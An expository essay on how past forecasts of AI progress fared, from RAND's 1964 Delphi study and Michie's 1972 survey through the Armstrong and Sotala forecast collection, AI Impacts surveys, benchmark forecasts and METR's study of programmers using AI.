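People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is known as the AI effect, often summarized as AI being whatever nobody has done yet. Newell described the same habit in 1983, writing that skeptics denied machines whichever mental ability seemed problematic at the time. It was purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s. In the 1960s, after programs had begun to solve problems, some people said that machines could never really learn.

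The habit distorts any tally of what machines can do. Suppose someone in 1988 had listed ten skills that were easy for people and hard for machines, and that machines have since acquired six of them. A speaker who illustrates the paradox today will mention only the other four and seem to be right every time. Narayanan observes that this has happened with computer vision, which people stopped citing as an example after the breakthrough of 2012.

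Successes at tasks that are hard for people can also seem to support the paradox. Chess had been considered a test of high intelligence, but after a computer won at it, many people decided that it had only ever required calculation. They then counted chess as another task that is hard for people but easy for machines, and few remembered that the win had taken forty years to achieve.

Some changes of mind are justified, however. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was a good reason to think less of chess as a test of general intelligence. The fairest way to tell a justified change from an excuse is to say beforehand what a success would mean. When ARC Prize launched its third test, for example, it stated that a perfect score would not prove that a system had human-level intelligence. It also keeps the old tests and their scores when it introduces harder ones, so anyone can see what has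 changed.

### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

As of January 2026, Narayanan considered open-ended reasoning "still very much unsolved." If he is right, most of the reasoning people are paid to do is not easy for machines.

The survey of ordinary jobs partly supports him. In Mertens and colleagues' results, law had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 49.8 percent, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0 percent, though the tasks tested were the written parts of a mechanic's job, not the repairs. Across all job families, raters judged only 27 percent of responses better than an average worker's.

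The ARC results also fit his distinction between closed and open domains. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games very well, but ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of life. The same caution applies to recent AI results in mathematics, where a computer can often check the proof.

However, a success rate of about half in law is not negligible, and it is an average over 41 models, many of them small or old. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models improved from about 60 percent to more than 70 percent between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025. Those tasks had no single right answer, so progress was not confined to closed domains. But the raters judged one response at a time. An expert also has to work out what the client's real problem is, notice what is missing from the file, and take responsibility for the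 result months later. This kind of survey doesn't measure those parts of the job.

METR's data contains a more direct test. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or its surroundings changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, as Narayanan would expect. But they improved about as fast on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Even these tasks were tidier than most professional work, since a program could score them, so the results are better evidence against a fixed barrier than evidence that AI will soon replace lawyers or scientists.

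## Surveys, collections of forecasts and their scores

The founders' forecasts can't show whether most researchers were too optimistic. Surveys are better evidence because they include people who would never have published a forecast. There are also large collections of published forecasts, and since about 2016 a growing number of milestone forecasts have reached their predicted dates.

### RAND's experts in 1964

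The Delphi method, which RAND invented, is a way to collect forecasts from experts without having them meet. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organizers then send everyone a summary of the answers and some of the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers. This is meant to stop people from following the crowd or defending a view because they have stated it in public.

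Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied. Just over half of those who replied were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered subjects from automation to weapons, and each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For many developments, the panelists estimated the year by which each had an even chance of happening. The table shows the results for some developments that involve computers.

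| Forecast | Panel's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shops check customers' credit through a direct link to banks | 1974 to 1979 | Roughly right |
| Automatic decisions are widespread in management and planning | 1979 | Only for routine decisions, such as reordering stock |
| Libraries look up and copy material automatically | By 1984 | Partly right. Lawyers could search full texts by computer from 1973 |
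| Machines translate between languages | By 1984 | About 30 years late for good translation |
| A machine reads IQ tests in English and scores above 150 | By 2000 | Missed. Programs that could read such questions came about 20 years later |
| Robots do many menial jobs | By 2000 | Missed |
| People print newspapers at home from an electronic signal | 2000 to 2010 | Too late. Newspapers were on the web by the mid-1990s |

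The panel's forecasts were good on storing and sending information but poor on language and robots, as Samuel's were in the same year. So people other than the founders also expected too much of AI. But some of the panel's errors on other subjects did not come from optimism about technology. It expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, about a billion too few.

The Delphi rounds made experts agree, but that didn't make their forecasts right. One question asked when drugs that change people's personalities would be in wide and accepted use. Within a few months, the median answer moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, though nothing had happened in that time to justify a 67-year change. Gordon and Helmer couldn't explain the shift because they had reworded the question between rounds and the panel's membership had changed. The study's summary of the world in 1984 included such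 drugs.

### Michie's survey in 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, ran the first known survey about human-level AI in 1972. He asked British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent answered 20 years or less, 32 percent between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50. (The total is 101 because of rounding.)

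Muehlhauser quotes Michie as saying there were 67 respondents, but Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives 63. Perhaps four people skipped this question. The percentages don't resolve the discrepancy, because no whole numbers of people out of either total give exactly these three figures.

The first two groups, almost 60 percent of the respondents, were wrong. Even so, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues that the respondents were not especially optimistic, because their median answer was 50 years, while most surveys between then and 2015 had medians of 30 to 40. She cautions that there were apparently only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years might have had to choose 50.

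Michie's survey is a strong reason to doubt that extreme optimism was widespread by 1972. Five years earlier Minsky had predicted success within a generation, but nearly three quarters of Michie's respondents expected it to take more than 20 years. The survey can't show what the same people would have said in 1960, before the failures in translation and theorem proving. Michie also didn't ask how confident they were.

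A year later, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reported a Delphi study of AI experts. The study listed hypothetical products and asked when each would exist as a prototype and when as a commercial version. Asking for both dates was a good design, because a forecaster can be right about the first and wrong about the second. The four researchers also wrote that machines were "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, but their 1974 article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum was titled "Intelligent machines are on the way". Judging the mood of the 1970s by magazine titles would therefore overstate the researchers' optimism.

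### The boom in expert systems

People who say AI has been repeatedly overhyped usually count the early 1980s as the second time. Companies were then buying expert systems, which researchers had turned to instead of the problems Samuel cared about. By 1986, an expert system called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by helping it put together customers' computer orders. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

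Muehlhauser concludes that this excitement was mostly about useful products for narrow jobs, not human-level AI. Senior researchers openly worried that expectations were too high. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter", a collapse in funding after disappointment, and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public.

Muehlhauser also points out that the largest collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were based on trends in computing power, not on expert systems. This evidence is weaker, because the collection may be incomplete. But if Muehlhauser is right, people in the 1980s overestimated a product, and that mistake has less bearing on forecasts of human-level AI.

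### Ninety-five forecasts

That collection began at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed the 95 that gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's.

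The forecasts came in different forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year given a 50 percent chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the forecast combined several opinions. If a forecast was only for a partial AI or for a superhuman one, he used its date without adjusting it. These rules are reasonable, but they discard the forecasters' uncertainty, so Good's "1994, plus or minus ten years" becomes 1994.

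Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about AI forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this because only 12 of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. They found weak support for the second belief, that forecasters always predict that AI is about 20 years away, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them.

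| Group in the paper | Forecasts | Dates 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |

Forecasts by experts and non-experts looked alike, and both resembled the 15 forecasts that had already failed. Expert forecasts often differed from one another by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not improved the forecasts and that new forecasts probably had the same faults as old ones.

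The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failed forecasts were bound to have fairly short horizons. A forecast made in 1970 for 20 years ahead could have failed by 2012, but one for 50 years ahead could not. The collection also could not contain any successes, since nobody had built human-level AI.

### An error in the spreadsheet

In 2016 AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded whether the forecast relied on "expert authority", meaning that someone had given a date from expert intuition without further argument. This label applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. An expert who used a model would therefore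 have counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Good and a few others were in both groups because they had made several forecasts in different ways.

So this data doesn't support the collection's best-known finding, that experts forecast AI no differently from anyone else. It doesn't show that experts do better, either. But the forecasts still disagree so widely that many of them must be badly wrong.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates and surveys from the collection, which left 65 individual forecasts. It found that forecasts made before and after 2000 gave dates a similar number of years ahead, though the few from before 1980 were more optimistic. People who volunteered a forecast in public gave dates up to about a decade earlier than people who answered surveys. This selection effect makes the published record look more optimistic than the field.

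Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by who had made them.

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists.
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012.
- About 19 came from other people. (He prints 29, but the groups would then add up to 75.)

Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created, so MIRI's contractors could find them easily. Searchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. The sample also affects the claim that AI is always 20 years away. More than a third of the 65 forecasts date from a two-year period, and a cluster among them shows what those people thought around 2011 rather than a habit dating from 1950.

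In an online discussion, *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, one reader of the paper made a related objection, suggesting that experts might have been converging on a date around 2040 and that non-experts might sensibly have copied them. Another participant replied that forecasters rarely cited each other and that he saw no sign of a consensus. The first reader then proposed checking whether experts would still predict about 2040 once the 2020s and 2030s arrived. If AI is always predicted to be 20 years away, the predicted date should become a year later every year.

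### Surveys since 2016

The surveys AI Impacts has run since 2016 suit this test better because they put the same questions to researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with an even chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
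| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | About 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The predicted date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved about 13 years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT. One would not expect this pattern from people who always answer "20 years". The latest date could still be wrong, since researchers across a field can overreact to one product.

A stronger reason for doubt comes from the 2016 survey, in which some respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 122 years, compared with 45 for every *task*. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should not be so much later. In 2023 the gap was still about 70 years. Researchers evidently don't have a settled estimate and form one in response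 to the wording of the question.

### Milestones that came too early or too late

The 2016 survey also asked about narrower tasks, and several of these forecasts can now be scored.

| Task | Median forecast | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | People still won that year's contest | Too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 | About right |
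| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not achieved by early 2026 | Too early |
| Write simple programs, such as a sorting routine, in Python | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 | Too late |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade in high school | About 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 | Too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in 2025, on an earlier year's paper | Far too late |

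The same people, answering in the same month, were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about mathematics. A general bias toward optimism or pessimism cannot explain both errors.

In this survey, experts predicted when a program would beat the best Go players after practicing on only as many games as a person plays in a lifetime. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, a few months before the survey, but not under this condition. Some news reports left out the condition and announced that experts had missed the date by more than ten years, and Go is often wrongly cited as another failure of the survey.

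Forecasts of when a computer would beat people at Go were too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs, guessed ten years, but it took two. Programs had been gaining roughly one rank a year, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolated from that to about the same date as Coulom. But AlphaGo used neural networks in a way that earlier programs had not.

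MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, was published in 2021. The best model at the time solved about 7 percent of them. Its creators calculated that a model would need about 10^35 connections to reach 40 percent if accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores models would achieve on four tests a year later.

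| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing pictures that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50 percent on MATH until 2025. Google's Minerva reached it with 5.4 × 10^11 connections, about 10^23 times fewer than MATH's creators had projected. Google had trained the model further on mathematical texts, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of many answers. The trend in model size did not account for these methods. People mention the MATH result far more often than the result in the last row of the table, which shows slower progress than expected.

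The Forecasting Research Institute found similar errors in a larger tournament it ran in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting politics and economics. Four of the questions were about AI performance, including on the MATH and MMLU tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the institute scored these questions in 2025, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25 percent and the superforecasters about 10 percent. For an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent.

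In another of the institute's studies, most experts in biology and security thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problems until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team when the institute published their answers in 2025. The institute has since started a panel of experts who regularly answer new questions, but many of the questions concern 2027 or 2030.

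Sometime between 2014 and 2021, forecasts about written work, mathematics and games went from being too early to being too late. For physical work, promises about driverless cars and forecasts about laundry from the same years were still too early, like those of the RAND panel. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't have proved too late yet, because it doesn't exist.

### Expert judgment

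Researchers often know which methods are about to work when outsiders don't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts gave the actual AI results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, although the superforecasters had proved their skill elsewhere. The two groups did about equally well across all the tournament's short-term questions, so the experts' advantage on AI seems to have come from knowing the subject.

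Armstrong and Sotala explain why this knowledge may not help much with human-level AI. Psychologists have found that expert judgment is good when the task repeats, the expert soon finds out whether the judgment was right, and the problem breaks down into parts. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a forecast of rain was right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait 40 years, and there is only one case. The only condition on Armstrong and Sotala's list that clearly favors AI forecasts is that everybody expects some errors.

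They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that mainly needs time and money, and people can estimate it fairly well, as when a company plans a video game. Insight is a new idea, and mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the 19th century. An expert who gives a date for AI has to know how much of the remaining work is grind, and experts disagree about that. The MATH forecasts suggest that the distinction isn't sharp, though. Asking a model to write out its steps was a small idea that was easy to try, and it raised scores by more than years of the previous trend would have.

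Expert judgment is therefore most useful for predicting specific tasks a few years ahead. Forecasts of human-level AI depend so much on the wording of the question that surveying thousands of researchers instead of hundreds does not make the median much more reliable.

### Extrapolating trends

Forecasts based on trends have the advantage that other people can check them. Armstrong and colleagues judged that models generally do better than unaided opinion, and hardware is the best example. Moravec forecast how much computing a person could buy for a few thousand dollars 30 years later, and he was about right. A simple calculation from search depth also gives roughly the right date for chess.

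In the late 1990s Moravec also set out what robots would be able to do at each stage, with a date for each.

| Stage | Date | Expected abilities | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | Get around and handle objects well enough for many household jobs | Missed. Robot vacuum cleaners were common, but did one job |
| Mouse | 2020 | Learn on the job from success and failure | Mostly in laboratories |
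| Monkey | 2030 | Rehearse actions in a model of the physical and social world | Not yet due |
| Human | 2040 | Reason abstractly and converse | Language models do much of this already |

Computers reached, on time or early, the speeds he thought the first two stages required, but the abilities did not arrive in the order he predicted. Household robots are more than 15 years late, while conversation came more than 15 years early and without the stages he thought it needed.

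The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on similar trends in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which contained many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check them, and somewhat under half were correct, which is surprisingly good for ten-year forecasts. Kurzweil's own count was 86 percent, so a forecaster's record can depend on who scores it.

Armstrong and his co-authors propose testing trends that nobody can fully explain by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes fairly well because many companies in many countries worked on it and no single event seems essential. Hanson had suggested using the dates of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict the next one. That fails the test because a different climate or a lack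 of coal in Europe might have moved those dates by centuries.

Benchmark trends are only partly reliable for forecasting. METR's measurements of task length follow a fairly regular curve, but the trends for Go and MATH also looked regular until somebody changed the method. A new method can make a benchmark extrapolation far too pessimistic within months. Forecasts of ability based on hardware trends can just as easily be too optimistic.

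### Should past hype lower today's estimates?

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, although forecasters in each period had arguments that seemed good to them. This record gives someone who hears a new forecast of ten years, from people with money or reputation at stake, a reason to expect a longer wait. It is the best case for using the outside view to predict a later date.

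The record of failed forecasts would look the same whether human-level AI were near or far. If it arrives in either 2030 or 2130, every forecast that had come due by 2026 will have been too early. A forecast that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives, so a list of failures compiled before then can contain only forecasts that were too early.

The hype was also less widespread than the argument requires. Michie's respondents were cautious, and the boom of the 1980s was mainly about something other than human-level AI. Muehlhauser adds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon, partly because they remembered the first failure. If researchers have already corrected for past optimism, a reader who lowers their estimates again is correcting for the same optimism a second time.

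Muehlhauser also considered what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thought that after fewer than 15 hours of reading, mostly guided by optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their view. After more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admitted that nobody can really know this in hindsight. But if he is right, someone in the 1960s could have reached a better judgment by studying the arguments, without a general rule for discounting enthusiasm.

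The failures show that the dates people gave contained little information about the true one. This is more a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended, than to move it later. The milestone results since 2014 support the same conclusion. Someone who had discounted every forecast about mathematics as hype would have done even worse than the forecasters.

### From a test score to practical use

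Even a perfect forecast of a system's test score leaves out most of what decides whether people will use it. Suppose an employee takes 10 minutes to write a report, and a program gets 90 percent of reports right. If checking each report takes 4 minutes and one in ten has to be rewritten, the average time falls to 5 minutes (4 + 0.1 × 10). If checking takes 9 minutes, the average is still 10 minutes, so the program saves no time even though its score is the same.

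Tests also cover only part of a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would obviously be better at reading scans within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Programs did become very good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare the results with the patient's history and talk to other doctors. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in the mid-2020s.

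In early 2025, METR tested forecasts of how much time AI would save programmers. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and specialists in economics and machine learning expected a cut of almost 40 percent. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. Models already scored well on programming tests, but these programmers knew their own projects thoroughly and had high standards, so they spent a lot of time checking and correcting what the AI wrote.

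The experiment is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers in 2026, because only 16 people took part and much better tools have appeared since. It is better evidence about forecasting, because the programmers still believed after finishing the work that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.
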